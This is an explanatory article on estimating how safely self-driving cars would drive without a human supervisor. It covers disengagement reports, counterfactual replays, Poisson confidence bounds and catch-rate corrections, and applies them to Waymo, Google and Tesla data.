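# Reliability of self-driving systems without a human supervisor: what critical disengagements do and do not show

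## Supervised driving, unsupervised driving and the failure rate in question

A self-driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle without a person working the controls. Developers usually test the system with a supervisor on board who watches the road and can take over. If they come to trust it, they remove the supervisor, and the car then carries passengers or drives empty.

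Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the largest operator of such cars in the United States. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that it ran driverless taxis in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, and Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it had roughly 4,000 cars by October. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone in September. Tesla runs a smaller driverless service. Zoox in the United States and Baidu and Pony.ai in China had started theirs by the end of 2025.

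The decision to remove the human supervisor from a self-driving car depends on how often the system would fail severely without one. Most of the road evidence available before that decision comes from driving with a supervisor in the car.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering society whose terms most of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The distinction that matters here is who must watch the road. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a Level 2 feature handles steering and speed while a driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. A Level 3 feature drives by itself under defined conditions, but the person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, also under defined conditions, nobody needs to drive to keep the risk down. Level 5 extends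 this to all conditions in which a human can drive. *Driving Automation Definitions*, which explains the standard to general readers, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

A level describes a role, not how well anyone performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Tesla relies on the same principle in *Article 39*, a dossier of evidence for European regulators. It places FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system it sells to car owners, at Level 2, and argues that the level expresses the design intention for the feature and does not measure what the technology can do. A prototype robotaxi that its developer intends for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle even while an employee sits behind the wheel, so the level alone does not show whether anyone is currently supervising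 it.

For judging reliability, it is more useful to ask whether a person is there to intervene. In *supervised operation*, the system drives while a person in the vehicle watches and must intervene when needed. In *unsupervised operation*, nobody in the vehicle is responsible for real-time intervention, though remote staff may still help. SAE (2021) distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person works the controls in real time, from remote assistance, in which that person gives the system information or advice while it continues to drive. Remote driving gives no evidence about the system alone, but driving with occasional remote assistance does, provided the system never needs advice within a second or two to prevent a crash.

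The *supervisor* is the person watching the system. This may be a trained safety driver in the driver's seat, a monitor in the passenger seat who can stop the car but usually cannot steer it, or the car's owner. They differ a good deal in training and in how long they can stay alert. According to Tesla, its cars track the driver's attention through visual and torque-based inputs, issue escalating warnings, and slow to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond.

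Any statement about reliability must also specify the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE, 2021) gives as examples heavy traffic on freeways with fully controlled access and a geofenced city centre. A failure rate measured in one domain may not hold in another. Waymo notes on its safety data page that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash figures nor those for human drivers cover driving in snow. In September 2026 the company opened its service in Denver, where it does snow.

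### One near-crash in both settings

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated driving to human control, started by the person or by the system. Most are harmless, as when an owner wants to choose the parking space, the system reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for, or a safety driver thinks the car is passing too close to a cyclist and takes over as a precaution. A *critical disengagement* is one that probably prevented a crash or a dangerous violation. The definition must include "probably" because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

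In a hypothetical case, a car under automated control is waiting to turn left at a city junction at dusk. An oncoming bus slows, a gap opens, and the system begins the turn. A motorcycle is coming up on the far side of the bus, hidden from the car's sensors. The safety driver glimpses a headlight through the bus windows and brakes. The car stops halfway across the lane and the motorcycle goes by. The fleet operator records one disengagement and no crash.

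If the same software drove through the same junction with the driver's seat empty, there would be no supervisor to brake. The system might detect the motorcycle half a second later and stop in time by itself, or the rider might swerve. The two might also collide, with a result ranging from a scraped panel to a death, depending on speed. Analysts try to work out which outcome would have followed by using a *counterfactual replay*, a simulation of the event without the supervisor's intervention.

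If the safety driver in the supervised drive had been looking in the mirror, the car might have hit the motorcycle, and the fleet operator would have recorded a crash. If the rider had swerved before the driver noticed anything, the drive would have continued and the operator would have recorded no incident. The same system error can therefore appear in the records as a crash, a disengagement or an uneventful mile, depending on what the driver and the rider were doing.

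The crash rate of a supervised fleet depends on both the system and the supervisor. The *hazard rate* is how often, per mile, the system creates or fails to handle a situation that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The *catch rate* is the share of those situations in which the supervisor prevents the crash. The decision to release the system without a supervisor depends on how often it would crash on its own. A low supervised crash rate is equally consistent with a system that seldom errs and with one that errs often but has a very good supervisor. A supervisor who catches 99 of every 100 hazards reduces the crash rate to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be.

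Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) active. Tesla credits the low collision rates in its dossier to the system and its supervision together, including the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps the driver engaged. It adds that safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" by the system. This is a fair way to judge the safety of a car that always has an attentive driver, but it helps little in judging a car without one, because a person was supervising the system for all of those miles.

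Regulators have begun to write the difference between supervised and unsupervised driving into their rules. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that, from July 2027, a Chinese standard will require Level 3 and Level 4 systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. The requirement applies to the system's own driving, so a manufacturer cannot count a supervisor's quick reactions toward meeting it.

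### Random failures and conceptual faults

Someone who sets an alarm clock every evening will forget once in a few hundred evenings. They know how the clock works and what it is for, and they could forget on any night. This is a *random failure*, meaning that a person or system fails in a small share of encounters with a situation they normally handle.

A *conceptual fault* in a self-driving system is an error in what the system represents, assumes or was specified to do, so that it fails nearly every time a certain kind of situation arises. Someone who never forgets to set the alarm but does not know that the clocks go forward in spring has a similar fault. They are usually punctual, but they will be an hour late on the same Sunday every year unless somebody explains. The circumstances in the world that activate the fault are its *trigger condition*, here the clock change. A *failure mode*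 is a group of failures with the same cause, so all the late Sundays belong to one failure mode.

Miles driven without meeting a trigger condition are no evidence of how a system handles that condition. If a trigger condition occurs on average once in 5 million miles of city driving and the system fails every time, a test fleet that has driven 3 million miles has about a 55% chance of never having met it. Until the fleet meets the condition, its record looks exactly like that of a system without the fault.

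Ordinary test practice can prolong this blind period. Test fleets tend to drive the same districts repeatedly, so they won't encounter a trigger condition that is absent from those districts, however many miles they drive. Supervisors also learn how the system tends to behave. If a safety driver always takes over before roadworks, the result will be a long series of routine disengagements there, and nobody will find out what the system would have done.

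The rate per mile does not distinguish the two kinds of failure. A system that meets a pedestrian at a crossing every 10 miles and fails at one such crossing in 500,000 fails once in 5 million miles, the same rate as the conceptual fault. Its failures would continue at about that rate wherever pedestrians cross in the usual way, but the conceptual fault could occur several times a day if the fleet moved to a town where the trigger condition was common. A single observed failure also supports different predictions in each case. After a forgotten alarm, the chance of forgetting it the next day is still one in a few hundred, whereas anyone who understands the cause of one late Sunday can predict the next.

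### Rates, exposure and what a 95% bound means

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by *exposure*, which is either the miles driven or the number of encounters with a kind of situation. Crash rates are usually given as crashes per million miles. Driving conditions matter as well as distance, since a million miles on empty roads tests a system less than a million miles downtown. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the scene, all of which may influence when an owner switches the system on.

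Counts of rare events also vary by luck. If the true rate is 1 crash per million miles and a fleet drives 3 million miles, the expected number of crashes is 3, but the fleet may well have one, or five. The standard description of this variation is the Poisson distribution. When the expected number of events is *m* (the rate multiplied by the exposure), the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is

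P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. For m = 3 the formula gives a 5% chance of no crash, 15% for one crash, and 22% each for two and for three. So a fleet whose system crashes once per million miles still has one chance in twenty of driving 3 million miles without a scratch.

Analysts can use a confidence bound to reason from a driving record back to a failure rate. If a fleet has driven 3 million miles without a crash, a true rate of 1 crash per million miles would produce that record only 5% of the time, and any higher rate would produce it less often. Statisticians therefore call 1 per million miles the 95% upper bound. The 95% describes the method, because an analyst who always calculates bounds this way will put them at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there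 is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1 per million miles, which could only be calculated with some prior view of how good the system is likely to be.

Small counts can differ widely from the expected number by chance. Waymo illustrates this with an examination that 30% of pupils in a district fail, so a class of 20 would have 6 failures on average. By the Poisson formula, a class would have 10 or more failures about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual standard. It would have 1 or none less than 2% of the time, which is rare enough to rule out luck by that standard.

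Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision due to the system's performance. The same calculation as above gives a loose upper bound of about 3.8 such collisions per million miles, which is no better than the rate at which American drivers get into police-reported crashes. This bound also applies only to the system with a Tesla test driver watching it.

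The formula also assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate over the exposure. Random failures come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but a conceptual fault can violate them badly. For instance, a dozen cars from one fleet may get stuck on the same flooded street in one afternoon, or the rate may change suddenly when the fleet moves to a new city. The bound then holds only for miles like those already driven.

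### How often human drivers crash

Whether a given rate is good enough depends partly on how well people drive on the same roads. A *benchmark* is the human crash rate used for comparison, matched as closely as possible for place and type of crash. The figures below are orders of magnitude. Except for deaths, they count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice.

| Severity | Human rate per million miles | Roughly one per |
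| --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash, including those that never reach the police (US) | 5 to 11 | 90,000 to 200,000 miles |
| Police-reported crash (US) | 3.3 | 300,000 miles |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo's cities) | 3.77 | 265,000 miles |
| Crash with an airbag deployment (Waymo's cities) | 1.61 | 620,000 miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death (Waymo's cities) | 0.21 | 5 million miles |
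| Death (US, counting people killed) | about 0.01 | 100 million miles |

Most of these numbers come from Waymo, which compiles them from state crash records and mileage data. The top row is the least certain. Its range of 5 to 11 comes from adjusting the police-reported rate for unreported crashes, which the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates at 60% or more of property-damage crashes and about 32% of injury crashes. Even that range leaves out contact too slight to bother either driver, whereas the operator of a driverless fleet must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage. Comparisons of minor crashes are therefore nearly worthless, and comparisons of serious crashes deserve more weight.

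The figure for injury crashes in the third row is higher than the figure for all police-reported crashes in the second because the two cover different roads and only the injury figure is adjusted upward for unreported injuries. The second row is a national figure that includes freeways and rural roads, while the third covers surface streets in five urban areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Human crash rates also vary widely among those cities. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A system with a rate of 0.2 would therefore have twice the human rate in Phoenix but about half the human rate in San Francisco.

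Waymo compares its crash rate with that of everyone who drives in the areas it serves, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In other research it has modelled an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. The same problem applies to the "competent and attentive" driver in the Chinese standard.

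## Counting disengagements and replaying what would have happened

A fleet operator can use its log of disengagements to estimate how a system would drive alone. Most disengagements are harmless, so the operator has to decide which ones count, then estimate whether each of those would have led to a crash if the supervisor had not intervened. Both steps require considerable judgement. Dividing the estimated crashes by the miles driven gives a rough failure rate for the system without a supervisor.

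### California's definition and the end of its reports

For about a decade, the best-known public figures on disengagements came from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to test self-driving cars. The state's first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history printed with the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*. Google was reporting disengagements by 2015. Each company with a testing permit had to report every year how many miles its cars had driven in automated mode, how often that mode had ended early, and why.

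The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a company to report a switch out of automated mode only when a failure in the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, adds that for cars without a driver, the rule covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

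Which disengagements a company reports depends a lot on how it interprets the word "required". If a safety driver takes over because the car is passing rather close to a cyclist, one company may decide in good faith that safety required it and another that the driver was just being careful. The regulator has also described the rule loosely. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is wider than the rule's own wording. If the department was inconsistent about what counted, the companies probably were too.

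The reports also left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* lists testing on private roads, in other states, in simulation and below SAE Level 3 as outside the reports' scope. Companies did not have to file reports for driving under a deployment permit, the licence for a service beyond testing.

In February 2026 the California DMV (2026) released the disengagement reports for December 2024 to November 2025, which covered more than 9 million test miles. They are probably the last, because on 28 April 2026 the state replaced its rules for self-driving vehicles and stopped requiring companies to report disengagements. The department explained that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

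The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces them with several narrower reports. Companies that test with a driver must report monthly every case in which the driver took over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. They must also report hard braking by the system on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, defined as a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and a loss of at least 3 metres per second in speed. Separate reports are required for driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and for miles driven. These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

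The braking thresholds leave less room for interpretation than the old definition did, but the rule on system failures is harder to assess. In the left turn with the hidden motorcycle, the system made no allowance for traffic it could not see, though every sensor and program may have worked as designed. A company could reasonably conclude that nothing had malfunctioned and file no report. The braking rule would not cover the event either, because the safety driver did the braking. But the causes that companies may give for a system failure include the actions of other road users, so the department may read "malfunction" more broadly than an engineer would. On the narrow reading, the new data will cover breakdowns well but will be a poor record of conceptual faults.

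### Why published rates cannot be compared

For 2018 Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in California, down from one per 5,595 the year before. Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, reported one per 5,205 miles in 2018. These figures don't show that Waymo's system was about twice as good, though it was natural to read them that way. More recent figures can't be used to rank systems either. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed to the 244 disengagements that the robotaxi developer Nuro recorded in about 158,000 miles in 2025, up from 103 the year before. It said that the data "isn't exactly a vote of confidence" in the service Nuro was preparing with Uber and Lucid.

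One reason is that the definition can change the count enormously. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses "disengagement" for every switch out of automated mode, whatever the reason, and notes that California's definition is narrower. It reports that 27 of the disengagements in 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019, less than 0.1% of the total, would have led to contact. There must therefore have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or one every 225 miles or less, which is about fifty times the rate Waymo reported to California for 2018. The state, year and software differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in definition.

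The instructions given to safety drivers also affect the disengagement rate. Suppose two companies each test identical software over 100,000 miles, and the software gets into 5 situations that would end in a crash and 95 that look alarming but would resolve themselves. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over all 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to, and they take over in the 5 dangerous situations and 5 of the others. The first company publishes a rate of one disengagement per 1,000 miles and the second publishes one per 10,000. The second company's rate looks better even though its software is the same and its testing was riskier, because a driver who waits to be sure will sometimes wait too long.

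The disengagement rate also depends on the route, so a company can lower it by driving a smaller share of its miles downtown. Waymo wrote in its 2018 announcement that it looks for places that challenge its cars, and that disengagements there are "a good thing" because they reveal problems to fix. If a company tests this way, its rate should rise when it starts driving in a harder district, even though its software is no worse.

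For these reasons, the published rate is a poor target. A company whose investors and critics watch the rate can lower it by making the system safer, which is slow, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, choosing easier streets or deciding that borderline takeovers were not required for safety. Nobody outside the company can easily tell which it did. Researchers studying the Californian reports found rates from 2 disengagements per 10,000 miles to 3 per mile. Such a wide range must reflect very different stages of development as well as different ways of counting.

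Disengagement rates still have some use within one company. If the definition of a disengagement, the drivers' instructions and the mix of roads all stay the same, a falling rate is evidence that the software now handles situations that used to lead to disengagements. It is not evidence that the rate will keep falling.

### Grading interventions by severity

Researchers can grade disengagements instead of counting them all. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km that included city streets, a rural stretch and some highway. A safety driver was on board, and a remote operator could also step in. The van drove 236 km (147 miles) in automated mode and had 30 disengagements,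 or one every 7.9 km.

An expert then reviewed the recordings and sorted each event into one of five categories. The counts below are based on the study's descriptions of the events.

| Category | Meaning | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical safety failure | Without the intervention an accident was highly probable | 13 together with the next category |
| Precautionary | The system misbehaved but would probably have recovered | See above |
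| Regulatory violation | The intervention only prevented a breach of traffic rules, with no immediate danger | 3 |
| Operational deadlock | The van stopped safely and could not find a way to continue | 8 |
| False positive | The system was driving safely and legally, so the intervention was unnecessary | 6 |

In eight of the 13 events in the top two rows, the van lost track of an object it had already detected. In one case it lost track of a bus directly ahead and began to accelerate toward it. Two more events involved vehicles hidden behind others. One of these closely resembles the left turn with the motorcycle. The van was turning left across traffic, a bus hid an oncoming vehicle that had right of way, and the safety driver intervened because the system detected the vehicle too late. In another two events, the link between the software and the vehicle dropped out while the van was steering,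 and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. The last event was a 2-metre error in the van's estimate of its position on the highway.

The rate depends heavily on which disengagements are counted. Counting all 30 gives one per 4.9 miles, and counting only the 13 that were critical or precautionary gives one per 11 miles. Counting the critical ones alone would give an even longer interval. Six of the 30 were false positives, in which a safety driver disengaged the system because they did not trust it, mostly as the van approached an object it had detected.

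All three events in the "regulatory violation" category were red lights that the system had read as green or off. They fall into this category because there was no cross traffic. If a lorry had been crossing, the same misreading could have put the van in front of it, and the expert would have graded the event critical. Grading by what was about to happen therefore mixes the seriousness of the error with whether anyone happened to be nearby. For estimating a crash rate, it would be better to count each misread red light as a fraction of a crash, equal to the chance that cross traffic is there. Under this report's definitions, running a red light may well be a dangerous violation even when the junction is clear, so up to 16 of the 30 could be critical disengagements.

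A high success rate per traffic light can still mean frequent failures. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. The route has 13 lights, so at that rate a disengagement happens at a light about once every six trips.

Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the grading is subjective. They used only recorded data and did not interview the safety driver, who may have seen something not in the recordings. The data, 30 events on a fixed route, are also too limited to characterise the software in general. The scheme could still be useful elsewhere because it separates cases where the car blocks a lane from cases where it hits somebody, which a single rate would combine.

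### Reports from Tesla owners

California's reports never covered the public's use of FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Some Tesla owners have tried to fill the gap by logging their drives on public websites and marking the disengagements they consider critical. The sites publish the average miles between critical disengagements for each software version.

These averages have all the problems of the company reports and others besides. Each owner decides what counts as "critical", usually from memory and without sensor recordings. A trained safety driver on the Autoware van intervened unnecessarily in 6 of 30 cases, and establishing that required the vehicle's logs. Owners have no such logs, so many of the events they mark as critical may be false alarms. Other critical events may be missing because the owner never noticed the danger.

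The reported rate also depends on which drives owners log. Suppose the system has one critical disengagement per 1,000 miles and owners drive 10 miles at a time. If they log every frightening drive but only a third of the uneventful ones, the site will show about one per 340 miles. Enthusiasts who enjoy posting flawless trips would bias the figure in the opposite direction. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and both may change when a new version draws attention.

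So the absolute figures deserve little weight. A large change from one version to the next is better evidence when the same owners are driving the same commutes, and the descriptions of individual events are probably the most useful part. If dozens of owners in different towns independently report that a new version hesitates at the same kind of junction, the version likely has a problem, whatever its disengagement rate.

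### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

Grading relies on an expert's opinion of what would have happened. A counterfactual replay replaces at least part of that opinion with a simulation. Schwall and colleagues describe the procedure Waymo used, which works as follows for the left turn with the motorcycle.

1. The analysts load the scene from the car's log: its position, heading, speed and acceleration just before the safety driver braked, together with everything its sensors recorded.
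2. They run the driving software on these inputs as if nobody had intervened. In the simulation the car carries on with its turn, and perhaps brakes by itself once the motorcycle comes out from behind the bus.
3. They check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as the recorded path of another road user. The real motorcycle rode straight through because the real car had stopped, so here the two paths probably overlap.
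4. An overlap is not yet a collision, because a real rider would have reacted to a car across the lane. The analysts therefore replace the recorded path with a model of how a person responds to such a surprise: a delay, then braking or swerving within human limits.
5. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the type of road user, the speed of impact and the angle.

Such a replay is more realistic than a wholly invented scene because everything up to the takeover really happened and only the next few seconds are simulated. Keeping the simulation short matters because the sensor data was recorded from the real car's path, and the further the simulated car departs from that path, the less the data matches what it would have seen.

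Waymo ran each replay with the software version that was on the car at the time, rather than the newest version. Engineers had improved the newest version by studying these same events, so it would have done better on them than on new ones. The results therefore describe the 2019 system, not its successor.

Most of the uncertainty lies in the fourth step. Suppose the motorcycle is travelling at 30 mph and is 30 metres away when the car blocks its lane, and the rider can brake at 7 metres per second squared. With a response time of 1 second, the rider stops about 4 metres short of the car. At 1.5 seconds, the rider hits it at about 14 mph, and at 2 seconds, at about 26 mph. All three response times are plausible for a person at dusk. The result of the replay therefore ranges from no collision to a serious injury, depending on half-second differences in the response time assumed for a modelled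 rider rather than the actual one.

### Google's thirteen contacts

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, made an early attempt to get a failure rate from replays in the disengagement report it filed with California in 2015. Its cars had driven 424,331 miles in automated mode with 341 reportable disengagements, or one per 1,244 miles. In simulation, 13 of the disengagements would have ended in contact with something.

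Thirteen simulated contacts in 424,331 miles is one per 32,600 miles. Applying the reasoning behind the upper bound to both sides gives a 95% range for the true rate. The Poisson formula gives a 2.5% chance of 13 or fewer contacts if the expected number over these miles is 22.2, and a 2.5% chance of 13 or more if it is 6.9. Dividing the miles by these two expected numbers gives a range from one contact per 19,000 miles to one per 61,000.

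This calculation uses the disengagements properly because it excludes the 328 that would have been harmless, so drivers who take over too readily don't make Google's result look worse. The result is still incomplete. It leaves out any contact that the safety driver failed to prevent, and it counts a brush with a plastic object at walking pace the same as a high-speed collision. The range also accounts only for chance variation in the number of contacts. If the replays misclassified four near misses as contacts, or four contacts as near misses, the estimate would be off by an amount that the range doesn't reflect.

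The simulated rate of one per 32,600 miles may not be directly comparable with the human rate of one crash of any kind per 90,000 to 200,000 miles, because the human figure leaves out the slightest contacts and the simulated one may include them. Even the favourable end of Google's range is worse than the human rate, but this shows at most that the system of that time was not obviously ready to drive alone.

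### Waymo's 6.1 million miles in Arizona

Schwall and colleagues applied the method on a larger scale and published the results event by event. Their paper covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and 65,000 driverless miles there from January 2019 to September 2020. It includes every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

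Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and 27 disengagements ended in contact when replayed in simulation, for a total of 47. The paper reports these as 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because in two of the real ones the safety driver had taken over just beforehand and made the impact milder. It counts those two by their worse simulated outcome.

| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
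| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Anything worse | 0 | 0 |

Of the 47 contacts, 46 happened, or would have happened, in the 6.1 million miles with safety drivers. That is about one per 133,000 miles, an estimate of how often the 2019 system would have touched something if it had driven those miles alone. Unlike Google's figure, this rate includes the contacts that the safety drivers did not prevent. Like other counts of minor contacts, it should not be compared with police-reported crashes, as Schwall and colleagues warn.

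All eight contacts at airbag level involved a traffic violation or other error by somebody else. In the worst, which was simulated, a driver turned left across the path of the Waymo car, which braked and slowed by 12 mph before the impact. In two others, a vehicle pulled out from behind an obstruction. Seven of the eight came from the supervised miles, a rate of about 1.1 per million, and the other was driverless. The 95% range for the supervised rate is roughly 0.5 to 2.4 per million. This easily includes the human rate of 1.61, which in any case comes from several cities.

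A driverless car can follow every rule, and so avoid blame, yet still crash more often than a person would if people are better at expecting others to break the rules. Schwall and colleagues note that the contacts were a tiny fraction of the incautious behaviour the cars met, which is some evidence that the system handled most of it. Other events look more like problems for Waymo to fix. In four simulated contacts, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right from the rightmost lane when another car tried to pass it on the right, and the software would have turned into the passing car. The other drivers behaved rashly, but four such contacts in one year suggest that the software did not predict the manoeuvre. In the three contacts with a pedestrian or cyclist, one real and two simulated, the Waymo car had stopped in a way that the other person may not have anticipated.

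The paper provides little evidence about serious crashes, as its authors acknowledge. There were none, actual or simulated. At the Phoenix human rate of 0.10 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, an average driver would average 0.6 such crashes over this distance and would have none more than half the time.

### How far to trust a replay

Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive". Some simulated contacts would not have happened in reality because the other person would have reacted sooner than simulated. Other events had no simulated contact but would have ended in a crash, for instance if the other driver had been looking at a phone.

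These errors may not cancel out. Waymo's models gave a single human response to each situation, so every disengagement counted as either a contact or no contact. Suppose that 1,000 of the disengagements each had a 1% chance of ending in contact, because one driver in a hundred would have been distracted. Replaying them with a model of a typical driver would produce no contacts, but the expected number is 10. As a remedy, the paper mentions running each replay many times with different human responses, which gives each event a probability of contact. The estimated number of contacts is then the sum of the probabilities. This takes more work and requires knowing how often people are distracted in such moments, but it seems clearly better for estimating a rate.

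Waymo used the models of human reactions only where the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, so modelled reactions could remove a contact but never add one. But the recorded path may have been a reaction to the safety driver. If a van driver braked because the safety driver swerved, the replay keeps the braking but removes the swerve, and the simulated car passes safely in front of a van that might have hit it in reality.

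Analysts also have to decide when not to model the other driver as a typical person. One of the eight airbag-level contacts involved a car driving the wrong way at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a halt in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That result assumes the other driver would not have reacted at all. Waymo based this assumption on the driving it had observed and on a judgement that the driver was badly impaired or tired. The assumption is reasonable, and here it counted against the company. But the models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases with other assumptions, and a developer that wants to remove its safety drivers has an interest in how such judgements turn out.

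California's new rules require companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes", so they cannot use a favourable replay to justify leaving one out.

The obvious way to test the method is to remove the safety drivers and see whether contacts occur at the predicted rate. The paper includes a very small test of this kind. At the predicted rate of one contact per 133,000 miles, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact. There was one, when another car ran into the back of a Waymo. That is consistent with the prediction, but it would also be consistent with a rate three times as high. Waymo also extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that collision, which makes the count a little less meaningful.

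Even with a better model of human reactions, replays would still leave out everything that happened without an intervention or a crash. If the safety driver missed a danger and the car avoided a crash by luck, the log has no event to replay. Replays also can't show how the car would handle roadworks if safety drivers always take over before reaching them. If the driver takes over 100 metres before the first cone, the simulated car drives up an empty lane for a few seconds, and the replay ends before it reaches the cones.

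## Correcting for what the supervisor hides

An analyst can't replay takeovers without a log of them, and the public has no such log for FSD (Supervised). It has only Tesla's figures for crashes that happened while an owner was supervising. To work out how the system would drive alone, an outsider has to start with these crashes, which owners failed to prevent, and estimate how many others they prevented.

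### The catch-rate relation

Write h for the hazard rate and d for the catch rate. The supervisor prevents a share d of the crashes that the hazards would have led to, so a share 1 − d still happens:

supervised crash rate = h × (1 − d)

With nobody supervising, every hazard ends in a crash, and the crash rate is simply h. Rearranging gives

unsupervised crash rate = supervised crash rate / (1 − d)

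For example, if a system creates 10 hazards per million miles and its supervisors catch 9 of them (d = 0.9), the fleet has 1 crash per million miles. Without the supervisors, it would have 10. The unsupervised miles per crash equal the supervised miles per crash multiplied by 1 − d.

The estimated unsupervised rate is very sensitive to the assumed catch rate, d, when d is high. Raising d from 50% to 51% increases the estimate by 2%, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles it.

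The formula assumes that supervisors cause no crashes, which isn't quite true. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD (Supervised) engaged left a street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from the federal accident investigators, cites data from the car indicating that the driver made a manual input before the crash. If drivers' own mistakes cause some of the recorded crashes, the formula makes the system look worse than it is. If they cause a fifth of the crashes, the system alone would go 25% further between crashes than the formula suggests.

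The relation also assumes that the system would drive the same roads, in the same conditions, with and without a supervisor. For privately owned cars this is probably the weaker assumption, because owners choose when to switch the system on.

Even a perfect supervisor can't prevent some crashes, such as being hit from behind at a red light, so their catch rate is below 100% if these crashes count as hazards. The Waymo data from Phoenix allow a rough estimate for trained drivers. There were 19 real contacts in the supervised miles and, according to the replays, the safety drivers prevented 27 more, so they caught 27 of 46, or 59%. This estimate carries all the uncertainty of the replays. Because it covers trained drivers and contacts of every severity, it can't simply be applied to car owners or to severe crashes.

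### Tesla's 5 million miles

In November 2025 Tesla published its most detailed crash figures up to then. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reported the company's claim that North American owners using FSD (Supervised) drove around 5 million miles per major collision. Tesla's figure for the average American driver was 699,000 miles. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset deploys.

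Tesla updated the figures in October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, owners drove 9.48 billion miles with the system in twelve months and had 1,579 major collisions, which Tesla gives as one per 6,006,200 miles. Tesla's updated estimate for the average American driver was one per 660,164 miles. The table below applies the catch-rate relation to both reports.

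| Assumed catch rate | Miles per major collision without a supervisor, November 2025 | The same, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| 99% | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Catch rate at which the system alone would equal Tesla's US average | 86% | 89% |

So the October figures are consistent with a system that, without a supervisor, would drive several times better than the average American, and with one that would drive eleven times worse. Tesla's reports don't include the catch rate, so the reader has to assume one.

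Tesla's figure for human drivers is also disputed. Tesla says it divides the total mileage of all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing. Cars often need towing even when their airbags did not deploy, so this count probably includes some crashes that Tesla would not class as "major" for its own cars. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Tesla has no direct national figure for minor collisions, so it multiplies the major-collision figure by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The minor-collision comparison therefore adds little independent evidence about other cars.

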